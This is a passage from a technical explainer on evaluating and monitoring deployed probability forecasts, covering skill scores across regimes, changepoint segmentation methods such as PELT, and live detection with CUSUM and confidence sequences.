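- Compute a skill score within each regime and average the skill scores, weighted by the number of cases. The first forecaster again gets 0, and the second gets −0.30.

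Only the second remedy removes the uneven weighting. The first weights each regime's skill by its outcome uncertainty, so the regime with a 50% event rate counts for 74% of the result and the one with a 10% rate for 26%. If a model had a skill of 0.4 in the 50% regime and none in the other, the first remedy would give 0.29 and the second 0.20. If the skills were swapped, the first would give 0.11 and the second would still give 0.20.

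The first suits an operator who cares about the total reduction in squared error. The second treats every case alike but becomes unstable when events are rare. A forecast that is 10 points too high has a skill of −0.04 if the event rate is 50%, and about −1 if the rate is 1%, so a single quiet regime could dominate the average. Hamill and Juras also warn that in small samples, a reference rate calculated from the same outcomes follows them too closely, which makes the model look worse than it is. They suggest checking any scoring method by applying it to forecasts that only state the local event rate and confirming that the skill is zero.

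### Simpson's paradox

Hamill and Juras relate their findings to Simpson's paradox, in which an association in pooled data disappears or reverses within every group. The forecasts and outcomes are independent on each island, and are associated in the pooled data only because both depend on the island. Hamill and Juras quote the statistician William Cochran's 1954 rule that combining tables of counts is legitimate only if the event can be assumed to have the same probability in all of them.

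Averaging across regimes can reverse the ranking of two model versions when a hospital phases in the new one around a changepoint. Suppose the event rate rises from 10% to 50%. The old version handles 800 cases before the change and 200 after it, with average Brier scores of 0.10 and 0.26. The new version handles 200 cases before and 800 after, and scores 0.09 and 0.25. The new version is better in both regimes, but its overall average is 0.218, compared with 0.132 for the old version. It looks much worse because most of its cases came after the change, when outcomes were harder to predict.

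Forecasting tournaments have a version of this problem even when the world does not change. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that Murphy's decomposition was designed for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. The tournament they studied, which was funded by a US intelligence research agency, had questions ranging from elections to disease outbreaks. An overall event rate means little for such varied questions, because it depends on which answer the organizers happened to list first.

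Suppose every question in a tournament asks about a change with a 10% chance, and a forecaster who says 10% each time gets a skill score of zero. If the organizers reword half the questions to ask whether things will stay the same, the forecaster says 90% for those. The Brier score is still 0.09, but the overall rate of "yes" is now 50%, so a reference forecast of that rate scores 0.25 and the skill score rises to 0.64. To address this, Merkle and Hartman regroup the answers at random many times and average the resulting decompositions. This removes the dependence on one arbitrary labelling, but the averaged base rate still does not describe any real class of events.

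### When knowing the regime is real skill

Some of the skill that comes from pooling can be real. Everyone on Hamill and Juras's planet knows which island they are on, but a hospital does not automatically know that its event rate has risen from 10% to 50%. A model that moves its forecasts to 50% on the day of the change has done something useful, but scoring it against each regime's own rate gives it no credit for this. That rate is also an unrealistically good reference, because an analyst can calculate it only after observing the regime's outcomes.

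Siegert recommends using as the reference the forecast that people would fall back on if they did not have the model. Siegert calls the overall event rate "often a poor choice" when the data have trends, seasons or a tendency to persist. In one example, Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period with a clear upward trend, using the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature. The discrimination term was 0.079°C when measured against the distribution of temperatures over all 27 years, but 0.043°C against a forecast based on the previous summer's temperature, so nearly half of the apparent discrimination was information already available from the previous summer.

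The same reasoning applies to the forecaster who states each regime's rate. Suppose each regime has 1,000 cases, and the hospital would otherwise forecast the event rate among the latest 100 cases. This running average would take time to catch up after the change, but its Brier score over the whole record would be only about 0.174. The forecaster's skill is 0.19 against the overall rate, about 0.025 against the running average and zero against the regime rates. The skill of about 0.025 is the relevant one for this hospital, because it would otherwise use the running average. A hospital that reviewed its event rate only every few years would gain more from the same forecasts.

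A skill score of 1 requires the forecaster to know every outcome in advance. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) gives a more informative upper limit, the skill of the best possible forecast given the available information. If the inputs in the two-regime record reveal only the regime, that limit is 0.19. The first forecaster has already reached it, so improving the model would require new inputs.

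Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects to skill scores partly for this reason and recommends reporting the plain difference between the two scores. Wheatcroft also shows that the ratio is biased in small samples. In one example, two sets of forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors and the same expected squared error. With ten cases, the expected skill of one relative to the other is −0.25 rather than zero. The difference between the scores has no such bias, but it still depends on the choice of reference, so it does not show which part of the first forecaster's advantage is real.

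### How a skill score can lose propriety

Dividing by a reference score can also remove the Brier score's main advantage, which is that it is proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain when this happens in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. If the reference rate comes from other data, such as an earlier year, and the analyst fixes the reference score in advance, dividing by it only changes the scale and the skill score stays proper. But analysts usually take the reference rate from the outcomes they are scoring. The denominator then varies with those outcomes, so the skill score is no longer proper.

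Suppose a forecaster must give one probability for ten independent cases, each with a true probability of 30%. If the window contains only one event, the constant reference scores 0.09. If it contains five, the reference scores 0.25. The skill score divides by these numbers, so errors count for more in windows with few events, where low forecasts do well. The skill score is undefined when all the outcomes in a window are the same. If those windows are left out, the forecaster gets the best expected skill by reporting 26.7%. With 100 cases the best report is 29.6%. Gneiting and Raftery note that Murphy showed the incentive to misreport disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows.

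A team that tunes or selects a deployed model by its average skill over many short segments can end up favouring forecasts that are too low. Adding more segments does not help if each one stays short. The team can avoid this bias by taking the reference rate from earlier data or by using differences in raw scores.

Jolliffe and Stephenson also show that skill has no natural zero. Meteorologists call a score equitable if it gives every constant forecast the same expected score, which might be desirable because no constant forecast separates one case from another. A strictly proper score that averages over separate cases cannot be equitable, because a constant forecast's expected score must be best at the true event rate and worse everywhere else. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) describes scores that are equitable and proper but not strictly proper,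 but these scores fail to penalize some substantial errors.

### Monitoring insurance prices

*Model Monitoring* (Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich, 2025) applies Murphy's decomposition to deciding when an insurer should replace a pricing model. The models in its example predict how many claims a driver will make per year. Refitting is expensive and can change customers' prices abruptly, so insurers want to do it only when a model has really deteriorated.

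The usual score for such models is the Poisson deviance, a relative of the log score that measures how much less likely the model makes the observed claims than a perfect fit would. Brauer and colleagues consider the raw deviance a poor monitoring tool because it is sensitive to outliers and has no absolute scale for comparing data sets. In their example of the second problem, a constant forecast had a deviance of 0.4517 on the policies used to fit the model and 0.4412 on new ones, largely because the new policies had fewer claims. The model's deviance fell by about the same amount, from 0.4299 to 0.4196, so the drop is not evidence that the model had improved.

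Even the layout of the data affects the deviance. When the researchers split the records so that each claim had its own one-day row, the deviance rose from 41.96 to 120.58, although the drivers, claims and predictions were the same. They recommend combining each policyholder's rows before monitoring.

Their alternative has two stages. The first uses the Gini score to test whether the model still ranks drivers correctly. This score depends only on the order of the predictions, and for yes-or-no outcomes it equals 2 × AUC − 1. The insurer repeatedly resamples old data that were not used for fitting to estimate the score's mean and standard deviation, then calculates how many standard deviations the score on new data lies from that mean. The two samples should be similar in size and in their mix of drivers, since a different mix alone can change the Gini score.

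The second stage tests calibration and divides miscalibration into two parts. The researchers first correct the model by fitting an intercept and a slope on the logarithm of its predictions. The resulting improvement in deviance is the global miscalibration. They then fit an isotonic regression, a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases as the prediction rises. The further improvement is the local miscalibration, which reflects errors at particular price levels. They simulate many sets of claims, assuming the model's predictions are correct, to judge whether either part is larger than chance would produce.

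If only the global test fails, the insurer can keep the model and apply the simple correction. If the ranking test or the local test fails, the insurer has reason to refit the model.

Brauer and colleagues tested the method on a well-known set of French motor policies. They replaced the real claims with simulated ones so that they knew every driver's true risk, and fitted a model that lacked some of the relevant information, as a real insurer's would. In the 67,801 test policies, they raised the claim rates of drivers over 30, with larger increases for older drivers. They tried three versions, in which a 60-year-old's rate rose by 15%, 25% or 40%. In a separate test, they raised everybody's rate by 10%.

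| Change in claim rates | Gini score | p-value of ranking test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 0.62 |
| Older drivers, weak | 0.268 | 0.20 |
| Older drivers, medium | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| Older drivers, strong | 0.255 | 0.016 |
| All drivers, 10% | 0.288 | 0.72 |

The ranking test correctly did not detect the uniform increase, which left the order of the drivers' risks unchanged. The calibration test detected it (p = 0.004) and correctly identified the miscalibration as global (p < 0.001) rather than local (p = 0.29). A ranking test would also miss the change in the running example, where a model forecasts 10% for every case, because a constant forecast has a Gini score of zero at any event rate.

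In simulations, the ranking test missed too many real changes at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers argue that leaving a bad model in use is worse than an unnecessary review, and suggest a level of 32% or higher. The true rate of false alarms is probably higher than these levels, because the test allows for chance variation in the new Gini score but treats the old mean as exact, even though that mean comes from a sample of similar size. If both sources of variation are counted, a nominal 5% test would raise a false alarm about 17% of the time, and a nominal 32% test about 48%.

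The method also assumes that the insurer knows when the regime changes. In the experiment, every simulated change applied to the whole test set, but real changes can happen in the middle of a year. If a model's predictions were 10% too low until June and 10% too high from July, the errors would roughly cancel over the year, and the model would probably pass the calibration test despite being wrong in every month.

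## Dividing a finished record at its changepoints

When nobody knows the date of a change, the analyst has to estimate it from the record. The usual method for a finished record is to divide it into segments that each fit a simple description well, while charging a fixed penalty for every cut so that the segments do not multiply without limit. (Raising an alarm while the model is still running is a different problem, which the next section covers.)

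### Costs and penalties

Suppose a record has 1,000 outcomes, with 60 events among the first 600 cases and 120 among the last 400. The model forecast 10% for every case. The event rate over the whole record is 18%. If the analyst cuts the record after case 600, the two segments have rates of 10% and 30%.

A segment's cost measures how badly its best simple description fits. For outcomes, the description can be one constant forecast. The constant with the lowest total log score is the segment's own event rate, and that total is the segment's cost. A constant forecast's total log score is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, treating them as independent. The lowest total is therefore the negative maximum log-likelihood, so segmenting with the log score is the same as segmenting by maximum likelihood. Runge, Kostic and colleagues (2026), in *Exact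 Multiple Change-Point Detection Via Smallest Valid Partitioning*, describe the negative maximum log-likelihood as a common basis for segment costs.

The whole record costs 471.4 as one segment and 439.4 as two, so the cut improves the log-likelihood by 32.0. To decide whether that is enough, the analyst minimizes

sum of segment costs + β × number of cuts,

where β is the penalty. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, use twice the negative log-likelihood as the cost, as many statisticians do. On that scale, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets β at p ln n, where n is the number of cases and p is the number of parameters that a cut adds. Here a cut adds two, a second event rate and the location of the cut, so the penalty is 2 ln 1000, or about 13.8. Twice the gain is 64.0, and the cut is easily worth making.

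### Searching for the best division

A record of 1,000 cases has 2⁹⁹⁹ possible divisions, too many to try one by one. Dynamic programming finds the best one by building on the solutions for shorter records. Let F(t) be the lowest penalized cost for the first t cases. Their last segment must start just after some earlier case s, so

F(t) = the minimum over s < t of F(s) + C(s+1, …, t) + β,

where C is the cost of that last segment. Setting F(0) = −β makes the first segment free of charge. The analyst works through t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, noting the best s each time, and then reads the cuts off backwards. In the example, the best s for t = 1,000 is 600, and the best s for t = 600 is 0, so there is one cut.

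This takes about 500,000 cost calculations for 1,000 cases, and about 25 billion for a record as long as the 223,840 entries from the BEACON intensive care model. Killick and colleagues' algorithm, PELT (pruned exact linear time), reaches the same answer with fewer calculations by discarding values of s that can never win again. With a likelihood cost, it discards s at time t if

F(s) + C(s+1, …, t) ≥ F(t).

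This is because splitting a segment never worsens the fit before the penalty is added. For any later end point, a last segment that starts just after t will therefore do at least as well as one that starts just after s. If events in the example occurred in a steady 30% of cases after case 600, the cut would improve the penalised total after about 50 more cases. After about 115, twice the gain would exceed two penalties, and PELT would no longer consider leaving the record uncut.

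PELT's expected running time grows in proportion to the length of the record if the number of changepoints does too. A monitoring record with only two or three changes does not meet that condition, but *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014) explains that the time is never worse than quadratic. In simulations, Killick and colleagues still found large reductions in running time.

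Binary segmentation is an older and usually faster method, with a running time of order n log n. It finds the best single cut, keeps it if the doubled gain exceeds the penalty, and repeats the search on each side. It can miss a temporary change. Suppose the event rate is 10% for 400 cases, 30% for the next 200 and 10% again for the last 400, with events spread evenly within each stretch. The best single cut has a doubled gain of 9.2, below the penalty of 13.8, so binary segmentation makes no cuts. Cutting at both changes has a doubled gain of 45.4, above the combined penalty of 27.6, so PELT makes both cuts.

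Binary segmentation can also add spurious changepoints. *Change-in-velocity detection for multidimensional data* (2025) gives a simulated example in which it adds one to a moving particle's path. On real data, PELT and binary segmentation can give very different results. Killick and colleagues applied both to hourly wave heights from a North Atlantic buoy between 2005 and 2012, looking for switches between volatile winters and calmer summers. PELT made 17 cuts, while binary segmentation made six, with none between 2008 and 2012.

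Runge and colleagues propose another exact method, which has no penalty. It accepts a segment only if a test finds no change inside it, then picks the division with the fewest acceptable segments, using total cost to break ties. The analyst directly controls what counts as a stable segment, but the result depends heavily on the test. A test that looked only for the best single cut, with a threshold of 13.8, would accept the whole 400-200-400 record as stable. A stricter version, which also tests every initial part of a segment, would reject it because the change is clear from the first 600 cases.

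### What to segment

To locate changepoints, an analyst has to fit something to each segment, such as the average raw score, the event rate, the average forecast error y − p, or a recalibration of the forecasts. Adding up the model's raw log scores within each segment is not enough, because the total is the same wherever the cuts fall.

The choice determines which changes lead to a cut. The table shows the gain, multiplied by two, from cutting the 1,000-case record after case 600, for the model that always forecasts 10% and for one that correctly moves to 30% at that point. The rows for averages use a squared-error loss that assumes normal noise of constant variance. The penalty is 13.8 in every row.

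| Fitted to each segment | Model stays at 10% | Model moves to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 67 | 70 |
| Event rate | 64 | 64 |
| Average forecast error | 67 | 0 |
| Recalibrated forecast | 64 | 0 |

Raw Brier scores produce a cut in both models' records. The evidence for a cut is slightly stronger for the model that made no mistake, whose score rose only because the outcomes became more uncertain. Event rates don't depend on the forecasts, so they show a change in the world whether or not the model adjusted to it.

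To recalibrate, the analyst fits two numbers, a and b, to each segment:

log-odds of the corrected forecast = a + b × log-odds of the original forecast.

The segment's cost is the total log score of the corrected forecasts. If the original forecasts are right, a = 0 and b = 1 before and after the change, and one correction serves for the whole record. A cut then gains nothing beyond chance, however much outcome uncertainty has changed. (When every forecast is the same, b has no separate effect, and the analyst fits only a.)

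For the model that stays at 10%, a single correction for the whole record would raise every forecast to 18%. The average model error would then be 0.025 in the first 600 cases and 0.042 in the last 400, or 15.0 and 17.0 in total. These add up to 32.0, which equals the improvement in log-likelihood from the cut, so the gain is all model error that a single correction cannot remove.

Searching for changes in the average forecast error is simpler, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose half the cases get a forecast of 20% and half get 80%, and these forecasts match the true rates for the first 600 cases. For the next 400, the true rates are 40% and 60%. The average error is zero throughout, so the search finds no change. In a recalibration fit, however, the slope b falls from 1 to about 0.29. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from splitting the record there is 47, which exceeds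 the penalty of 20.7 for three parameters.

Recalibration finds changes in miscalibration, so a model that is wrong in the same way throughout produces no cut, although a and b will show the error. It also misses changes that the forecasts cannot reveal, such as a risk that rises in one group and falls in another when both groups receive the same forecast. It is slow because each candidate segment needs its own regression, whereas event rates need only running totals. Allowing cuts only between days or weeks reduces the computation.

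Recalibrated forecasts are usually the best choice for judging a model. Event rates are also useful, because a cut that appears in the rates but not in the recalibration suggests that the model adapted.

### The penalty and the minimum length

A penalty is necessary because extra cuts almost always improve the fit, even in a record where nothing changed. *Cross-validation for change-point regression* (2021) shows that, for squared error, one false cut in a stable record of n cases lowers the error by an amount of order ln ln n, which hardly grows, but two false cuts lower it by order ln n. Two cuts can isolate the most extreme run of cases anywhere in the record, and a longer record has more runs to choose from. The BIC penalty grows with ln n, but Akaike's criterion, another common choice, adds a penalty of 4 for each two-parameter cut regardless of the record's length, so it tends to produce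 false cuts in long records.

In *Consistencies and rates of convergence of jump-penalized least squares estimators*, Boysen, Kempe and colleagues (2009) proved that if the true signal is a series of steps with independent noise, and the penalty grows somewhat faster than ln n, the estimated number of steps is eventually correct as the record grows. This offers some reassurance for a long record but does not settle which penalty to use on a short one, and Runge and colleagues still call calibrating the penalty "a significant challenge".

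The choice of penalty can greatly change the number of changepoints found. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) applies PELT to a measure of how much the agents' output drifted from one run to the next. It finds 17, then 5, then 3 changepoints as the penalty rises, and treats the 3 that remain at the largest penalty as the strongest candidates. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) gives a fast way to find the best divisions over a range of penalties. The exact penalty hardly matters in the worked example, because the cut at 600 remains at any penalty below 64.

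A minimum segment length also prevents false cuts around short runs of events. In a record with a 10% event rate, four events in a row at the very end would justify their own segment under the BIC penalty, because a forecast of 100% fits them perfectly. *X-BCD* (2026), which looks for changes in behaviour using home sensors, sets the minimum length from domain knowledge and tunes the penalty separately. For a monitoring record, a sensible minimum is the number of cases needed for a useful estimate. With 100 cases and a true event rate of 10%, the estimated rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. Fitting a recalibration with two parameters requires more cases.

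### How precisely a change can be dated

In the worked example, the evidence that the rate changed is overwhelming, but the date is less certain. With the rates kept at 10% and 30%, moving the cut 20 cases later would reduce the log-likelihood by an average of 3.1 (standard deviation 2.8), and moving it 20 cases earlier would reduce the log-likelihood by an average of 2.3 (standard deviation 1.8). A chance cluster of events could easily outweigh reductions of that size, so an error of 20 cases is quite possible, though an error of 100 is unlikely.

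A longer record would barely help, because only cases near the change help to date it. Boysen and colleagues found that the error in a jump's location, as a fraction of the record, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of cases, so the error measured in cases stays about the same. The size of the change matters much more. If the rate had risen from 10% to 15% rather than to 30%, the uncertainty would be roughly twelve times as large.

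A bend, where a quantity starts to drift without a jump, is harder still to date. Ng, Tang and colleagues looked for both kinds of change in 612 daily returns of Hong Kong's Hang Seng stock index in *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series* (2026). They dated a jump to 27 October 1997, during that year's financial crisis, with a 90% confidence interval from 20 October to 3 November. They also found a bend in August 1996, but its interval ran from April to December.

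Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification*, assign a probability to every possible date of a change, then build a set of dates, adding the most probable first, until their total probability reaches a chosen level such as 95%. Their method handles changes in the mean, the variance or both, and they adapted it to counts. An operator can recompute the segment scores with the cut at the earliest and latest dates in the set to check whether the conclusions depend on the exact cut. Even when a segment is dated correctly, its score is harder to trust because the analyst chose the segment after seeing the outcomes, and a later section discusses how far to trust it.

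### Dates that are already known

Some changes have known dates, such as the release of a new model version or a change in how an outcome like "readmission" is defined. The analyst should divide the record at those dates without adding a penalty, then search for further changes on each side. This applies even if the event rate looks the same before and after, because the scores on each side are for different models or different outcomes.

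Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026) note in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* that US weather stations typically replace or upgrade their gauges about every 25 years, which often shifts the measurements even though the weather has not changed. If a station kept no log of its equipment, an analyst would have to find those shifts statistically. The version field in a MedLog record provides such a log for software updates.

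Knowing the date also makes a test more sensitive. Suppose the record has 60 events in the first 600 cases and 60 in the last 400, so that the rate rises from 10% to 15%. Twice the gain from a cut at 600 is 5.6, which is below the search penalty of 13.8. But if a new version went live after case 600, the analyst has only one date to test, and the increase is statistically significant because 5.6 exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% threshold for one extra parameter. The lower threshold is valid only if the date comes from outside the data. If the analyst notices a bump on the chart and then looks through the release notes for a change near that date, the search penalty still applies.

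### Correlated scores and changing variance

The cost functions used so far treat cases as independent given the segment's parameters. Monitoring records often break this assumption. BEACON, for example, generated an average of more than 1,000 entries per admission, and successive forecasts for one patient have much the same outcome. A single patient with an unusual course could therefore look like a separate regime.

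Grantham and colleagues use the global temperature record to show how much correlation matters. They accept that warming sped up around 1974, and discuss reports of further surges in the 1990s and 2010s. Successive deviations from the trend have a correlation of about 0.53. Once they allow for this correlation, the apparent surge is no longer statistically significant and would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. In the simplest model of correlated noise, a correlation of 0.53 multiplies the variance of long-run averages by about 3.3. The gains from false cuts grow by a similar factor, so a penalty of 13.8 protects against them only as well as one of about 4 would with independent data.

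An analyst can keep one entry per patient, or include the correlation in the segment cost. Keeping one entry per patient loses information. With a model that allows for strong correlation, the analyst may miss a real change, because a shift in level also makes neighbouring values resemble each other.

Changes in variance also cause false cuts. Ng and colleagues simulated series whose noise shrank smoothly and then grew again, with no abrupt changes. An older method that allows for gradual change but assumes constant noise variance found an average of 1.87 changepoints. Raw scores are prone to this problem because their variance depends on the forecasts and the event rate. They are also skewed, so a few very bad log scores can dominate a division based on squared error. *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) adapts PELT to data whose distribution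 is unknown, which helps with the skew, but raw scores still depend on outcome uncertainty.

Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series*, handle both correlation and changing variance with a new version of binary segmentation. They test each stretch for a change in the mean instead of using a fixed penalty. To find out how large the test statistic could be by chance, they repeatedly multiply differences between neighbouring blocks of data by fresh random numbers. Because the blocks come from the record itself, they preserve its correlation and changing variance.

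Cai and Zhou also divide the permitted error rate in proportion to each segment's length. With an overall rate of 5%, they would test the full 1,000-case record at 5%. If they cut it at 600, they would test the first part at 3% and the second at 2%. In large samples, the chance of any false cut in a record without changes is then about 5%. When there are changes, the method finds the correct number of them at least 95% of the time, provided they are far enough apart and the correlation fades quickly. An operator could apply the method to forecast errors, although it would miss errors that cancel out on average.

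### Gradual drift

All these methods assume that the fitted quantity stays constant between cuts. If it drifts instead, the best division approximates the drift with a series of steps, and the number of steps depends on how much data the analyst has.

Suppose the event rate climbs in a straight line from 10% to 30% over five years, with no changepoints. Each added segment improves the fit to the line, and the benefit grows with the number of cases, while the BIC penalty grows only with its logarithm. Leaving chance variation aside, the best division of those five years has two segments if the record has 1,000 cases, three if it has 10,000, six if it has 100,000 and about twelve if it has a million. The number of segments grows roughly as the cube root of n/ln n, which is consistent with the rate Boysen and colleagues proved for penalized step functions approaching a smooth curve.

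Ng and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1,000 simulated series of 2,048 observations each, in which the relation between successive values drifted smoothly from strongly positive to strongly negative. A method that assumes stable segments found an average of 2.18 false changepoints per series, and at least one in every series. Their own method, which lets the parameters follow a curve within each segment and cuts only where the curve jumps or bends sharply, found an average of 0.03. It was less reliable when the noise variance drifted, reporting at least one false changepoint in 32% of the series. It is designed for continuous measurements such as stock returns, so an operator could not apply it directly to yes-or-no outcomes.

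Drift can also hide real changes. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Point Processes* (2025) finds that when an event rate both varies smoothly and jumps, fast enough smooth variation can mask the jumps. Removing a trend before segmenting can partly remedy these problems. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* removes a straight-line trend, but any curvature that remains can still produce false changepoints.

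If the number of segments keeps rising as an analyst adds data from the same period, drift is a likely explanation. The segments can still summarize how the rate moved, but their boundaries do not mark the dates of particular events.

Bastian and Dette (2025), in *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, test whether the mean has moved further from an earlier average than some amount that matters in practice, without dividing the record. The mean may drift, jump or do both. Their example is whether global temperature has risen more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial average. The test compares the earlier average with the averages of later windows of many lengths, so it can detect both a short large departure and a long modest one. An operator could use it to test whether the average forecast error has ever moved more than 5 percentage points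 from its first-year level. If no threshold is obvious, the analyst can report the largest one that the data clearly exceed. The test does not supply a window for estimating current performance. Under gradual change, the analyst has to choose how much recent data to average, which a later section discusses.

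## Detecting a change while the model is running

An operator who wants to act on a change while the model is running has to decide after each outcome whether the evidence so far justifies an alarm. Waiting for more outcomes makes the decision more reliable but leaves a failing model in use for longer.

### Why repeated tests end in a false alarm

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the operator runs it once, on a sample whose size was chosen in advance. If the operator instead tests each day's forecasts separately and nothing ever changes, the first false alarm comes after 20 days on average, and the chance of a whole year without one is less than one in 100 million.

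Testing all the data collected so far, instead of only each day's, slows the accumulation of false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated records of yes-or-no outcomes with a true rate of 60% and computed an ordinary lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The bound kept to that error rate when they checked it once per record, but when they rechecked it as outcomes arrived, the share of records in which it had exceeded the true rate at least once soon passed 10%. With unlimited checking, that share would reach 100%.

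Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied companies that use one language model to grade another's output and watch the grades for changes. According to Li, these companies usually compare a rolling window of grades with a baseline after every new observation, testing at the 5% level. On streams with no change, this method raised a false alarm 75% of the time for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries.

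An operator can restore the 5% guarantee by dividing it among the tests, for example in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. But the hundredth test then has a level of about 0.0003%, so only a very large change will trigger it. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections lose a lot of power because they don't account for the overlap between successive tests.

Methods designed for continuous monitoring offer one of two guarantees. *gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) defines both. The first limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With a 5% limit, at most one stable model in twenty will ever trigger an alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. The second concerns the average run length, the average number of outcomes before a false alarm. A monitor with an average run length of 1,000 will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually, and typically has about a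 63% chance of doing so within the first 1,000 outcomes.

With an average run length of 1,000 forecasts, a model that makes 2,000 forecasts a day, about as many as BEACON, would trigger two false alarms a day. Its operator would need an average run length of 730,000 to reduce that to one a year.

### CUSUM and the log score

The classic live method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The operator specifies an alternative to the current model, such as a forecast of 30% in place of 10%, and keeps a running total W:

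W(n) = max(0, W(n−1) + ℓ(n)), starting from W(0) = 0.

Here ℓ(n) is the logarithm of the ratio of the alternative's probability for the nth outcome to the current model's. The operator raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

Because a log score is minus the logarithm of a probability, this is the same as

ℓ(n) = log score of the current model − log score of the alternative.

CUSUM therefore adds up how much worse the current model scores than the alternative. In the running example, each event adds 2.303 − 1.204 = 1.099 to the total, and each non-event subtracts 0.251. The total tends to fall, by an average of 0.116 per outcome, while the true rate is 10%, and rises by an average of 0.154 per outcome once the rate is 30%. The floor at zero stops a long good record from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to overcome.

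That 0.154 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same number that measured the model error in the log score after the change. It also determines how quickly an alarm can come. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the average delay of CUSUM as approximately b divided by the divergence, and a threshold of b = ln(1000), or 6.9, guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000. The delay is then about

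ln(1000) / 0.154 = 45 outcomes.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence. An alarm requires ln(1000) units, or about 6.9, and each outcome supplies 0.154 on average. The paper is about detecting when a language model starts to make things up, using signals that supply an estimated 3.5 units per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, two tokens would be enough for an alarm.

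*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reviews the theory behind this. When the average run length is long, no method with the same run length can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, and a slight variant of CUSUM is exactly optimal. Because the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the average run length, raising the run length from 1,000 to 730,000 increases the delay only from about 45 outcomes to 88.

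The threshold ln(1000) is cautious. In the running example, the true average run length would be roughly 14,000, because the total usually overshoots the threshold and because most rises from zero soon fall back to it. An operator who set the threshold by simulation to get an average run length of 1,000 could lower it to just over 4 and detect the change in about 25 outcomes.

Like the recalibration fits in the previous section, CUSUM has the advantage of not reacting to outcome uncertainty alone. For a model with varying forecasts, the alternative could be the same model with 1.35 added to its log-odds, which turns a 10% forecast into 30%. If the patients become harder to predict but the model's forecasts stay correct, the alternative still scores worse on average, so the total stays low.

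But CUSUM needs a suitable alternative. With 30% as the alternative, the total tends to rise only if the true rate exceeds about 19%, and it falls even faster if the rate drops to 2%. The operator would need a second total, with an alternative below 10%, to detect a drop in the rate. The guarantee also assumes that the model's forecasts were correct before the change. A model that was always slightly miscalibrated could trigger alarms more often than the guarantee allows.

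### Testing whether the score has become worse

Podkopaev and Ramdas require neither a specified alternative nor a correct model. They ask whether the model's expected score in use is worse than its expected score on the original data by more than some tolerance. Their hypotheses are

no harmful change: R(target) ≤ R(source) + ε

harmful change: R(target) > R(source) + ε,

where R is the expected score, "source" means the original data, "target" means the data in use, and ε is the tolerance. An operator might set ε at 0.02 for the Brier score.

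Neither expected score is known exactly, so the test uses a confidence bound for each. Original cases that the developers did not use for training give an upper bound on the source score. Outcomes observed after deployment give a lower bound on the target score, which the operator updates as new outcomes arrive. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the target exceeds the upper bound on the source by more than ε. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, because a false alarm requires at least one of the bounds to be wrong.

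The lower bound has to hold at every moment, not only at one chosen sample size. Statisticians call a series of bounds or intervals with this property a confidence sequence. One way to build it is to imagine a gambler who bets that the average score is above some value m. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and each new score s multiplies it by

1 + λ(s − m),

where the gambler chooses the stake λ before seeing s and keeps it small enough that the money can't become negative. If the expected score is really m or less, the bet is fair or unfavorable, so the gambler's expected wealth never exceeds one unit. Such a wealth record is an e-process. By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. When it does reach 40, the operator can rule out m, and the lower bound is the smallest value that the operator has not yet ruled out.

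This reasoning requires scores with known limits, so it works for the Brier score but not for the log score. A model might average a log score of 0.1 over its first 10,000 cases and still have an infinite expected score, if one case in a million is an event to which it gave zero probability. No sample can rule this out without further assumptions, so the operator cannot calculate a finite upper bound on the source score. To use the log score, an operator can first limit all forecasts to between 1% and 99%, with the drawback described earlier. CUSUM can use log scores without this limit because the operator specifies the distribution that outcomes follow before the change.

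Podkopaev and Ramdas distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, then gave it digits they had blurred, shifted or overlaid with a zigzag. They counted a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate as harmful. Only shifting the digits was consistently harmful, although to a person it is arguably the mildest of these changes. A test for any change in the images would also have raised alarms for the harmless changes.

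However, whether a change counts as harmful depends on the score. The Brier score includes outcome uncertainty, so the test could raise an alarm when the event rate rises, even if the model adjusts at once. It could also miss a fall in the rate to which the model does not adjust. To test for model error, an operator could apply the method to the difference in Brier score between the model and a recalibrated version fixed in advance. Like the Brier score itself, this difference stays within known limits.

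### Running averages and restarted tests

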